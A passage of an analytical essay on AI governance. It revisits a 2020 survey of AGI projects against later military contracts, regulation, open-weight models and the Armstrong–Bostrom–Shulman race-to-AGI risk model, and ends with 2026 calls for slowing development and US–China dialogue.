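Baum had heard warnings about this kind of blind spot. In 2018 he attended a meeting on AGI and the great powers with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, whose work on races informed the surveys. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper based on the meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues cautioned that they had mostly Western backgrounds. They also criticised the American habit of describing China as one closed actor with a single plan for AI, when many agencies and companies there had their own plans.

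### Militaries and governments

Only nine of the 72 projects had known military connections. Seven were American, and most of these were university projects funded by military research agencies. The exceptions were Cyc, which had worked for American defence agencies on problems such as terrorism analysis, and Soar, whose spin-off company advertised military uses. The other two projects were Chinese and had collaborated with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

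Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was visibly pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they said a secret programme was possible. They could not determine whether 61 of the projects, including OpenAI and DeepMind, had military connections.

None of the nine became a frontier developer. In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies that did (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), for prototypes that could help with both combat and administration. The survey counted any military funding as a military connection, so all three record-setting developers would now have one.

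These contracts don't mean that the military drives AGI research. OpenAI's was worth at most $200 million, about 1 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The department was a customer, and in early 2026 it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to stop using its products. Fitzgerald and colleagues had found in 2020 that projects with military connections seemed to set their own goals, as Anthropic tried to do here.

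A secret military project is still possible, but it would now be harder to hide. To match the leading companies, a military would need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, or time on one that a company owns.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also expected governments mainly to regulate AGI research rather than drive it. This has been most accurate in Europe and China. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although the EU has since postponed some of the Act's other rules to 2027 and 2028. China has regulated public chatbots and similar services since August 2023, and many providers must pass a security assessment before launch. Its rules focus heavily on the content these services produce for the public, so they only partly concern the kind of risk the surveys covered.

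The United States has regulated AI much less. States such as California have passed laws on frontier AI, while the federal government has relied largely on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

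The American government has also promoted the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. They also cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government has not set up such a programme, and private companies still pay for most of the work. But it does more than regulate, since it wants its companies to win and controls which foreign rivals can buy their chips.

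BAAI is another partial exception. With state backing, it trained one of China's first very large language models, and some of the people involved went on to build a leading company. The survey's finding that governments had little interest in developing AGI was therefore less well supported for China than for the United States.

### Open code, open weights and chips

In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had some AGI-related code online and another five offered code on request. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this would complicate any policy because the research "could in principle be done by anyone, anywhere". Projects with open code made up 46 per cent of the total, although they wrote of a "preponderance". In the original 2017 set, a majority of projects had open code (25 of 45).

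The survey's worry combined several kinds of access that are easier to judge separately.

| What a person has | What the person can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training a model | Study the method and try it on a small scale | Data, chips and money for a large training run |
| The trained model's weights | Run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards | The means to train a better one from scratch |
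| Enough chips and data | Train a new model | Skilled staff, if nobody has published the method |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and without them a language model's code produces gibberish. The survey classified OpenAI as open, but OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. A policymaker who relied on that classification would have thought OpenAI's work was much easier to copy than it was.

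Several later leaders do publish weights, and the models are good. Epoch AI reported in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its capabilities index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that the true gap may be wider because companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models.

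Many of the best open models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's scores for models up to June 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, at 152.7. Zhipu was missing from the survey, yet people almost anywhere could download its model for free, including in the many countries that had no AGI project in 2020.

The prediction about "anyone, anywhere" has therefore come true for using and adapting advanced models, but not for making them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, which is about 31 times as many as GPT-3 took and far more than a hobbyist could pay for.

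The difference affects policy because a government can watch the few companies able to train such models, but nobody can recall every copy of the weights once a company has published them. The four-month average suggests that regulators might have little time after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one.

### The model behind the fear of a race

In the race model that Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, several teams compete to build the first AGI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety level s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

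Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as a measure of how a team compares a rival's victory with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

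Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only if its safety level is below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore cut corners if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ / e. To stay in front, the leader must keep its own safety down to Δ / e, so the risk is:

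Risk of disaster = 1 − Δ / e

(If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can afford full safety and the risk is zero.)

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 40 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent if the lead shrinks to 0.1, or to 70 per cent if the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity rises to 1.

The number of teams matters because it affects how far ahead the leader is. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1 / (n + 1). With full enmity, the average risk is 67 per cent for two teams and almost 99 per cent for 72. But that calculation gives a lone programmer on GitHub the same chance of leading as DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that the model assumed an even spread, and their own data on project size showed that this assumption was unrealistic. The number of serious contenders was much more useful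 for estimating the risk than the total of 72.

They also saw reasons for hope. The projects were concentrated in friendly countries, many had humanitarian goals, and some shared staff, owners or research. They thought this suggested a community working towards a common goal, and that a risky race might be avoidable.

### A closer race between fewer companies

The evidence since then is mixed on the number of teams and unfavorable on how close they are. Only three developers have set records since 2023, which in the model is much safer than 72 equal contenders. But their leads have been short. GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for 352 days, while Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks, and none for as long as 100 days.

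That count makes the race look somewhat closer than it was, because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

Still, the companies were very close by mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0 on the index, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A difference that small could easily be noise. The companies had little room to slow down without losing first place. But nobody can convert the gap into a risk of disaster, because the index and the race model measure capability in different units.

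Armstrong and his colleagues also found that risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Today's developers can compare their models on public rankings within days of a release. Rendall and colleagues worry that countries will know too little about each other. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments might disagree about who is stronger, and both might go to war expecting to win. Better information could therefore make war less likely while encouraging companies to cut corners.

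Enmity is the hardest part to judge. Of the 72 projects, 38 stated humanitarian goals, but a company can sincerely want AGI to benefit everyone and still believe that it must win for that to happen. Shared staff have not prevented rivalry either. People from OpenAI started both Anthropic and xAI, so the connections that Fitzgerald and colleagues found reassuring were also one way new competitors got started.

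Governments use openly competitive language about AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" However, they argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. If they are right, much of the hope expressed in the survey for the two countries is still justified.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster would restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it does not. Every player in the model suffers the same catastrophe whether it deployed its system or waited, so the severity of the catastrophe does not affect its choice. In Armstrong's model, the risk of disaster does affect the choice, because the winner's caution determines how likely disaster is. The more a company believes that its own restraint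 would lower the danger, the less the 2025 paper's pessimistic result applies to it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue for restraint partly because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, including misuse and loss of control. Solving one technical problem would leave the other risks in place, and developers in a race put less effort into reducing each of them.

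### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower race in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Some staff wanted more, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had resigned earlier that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

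Public agreement between rivals fits the hope expressed in the survey better than almost anything else since 2020. But the step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted would not slow either of them down, and neither has announced an agreed limit on the pace of development. The companies also disagree. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and a company that is behind has little reason to help the leaders stay ahead. In the race model, a promise by two of the three leaders to slow down would help only if they trusted the third, and everyone close behind, not to use the time to catch up.

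The two governments have started to talk as well. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the results of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that month included a channel for discussing AI incidents. After the 2018 meeting, Duettmann and colleagues had recommended starting this way, with early cooperation on concrete, lower-stakes problems, so that the habits and contacts exist when a harder problem arrives. The two sides plan their next exchange by November. Neither has offered to limit what its developers may build, and days after the summit Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.
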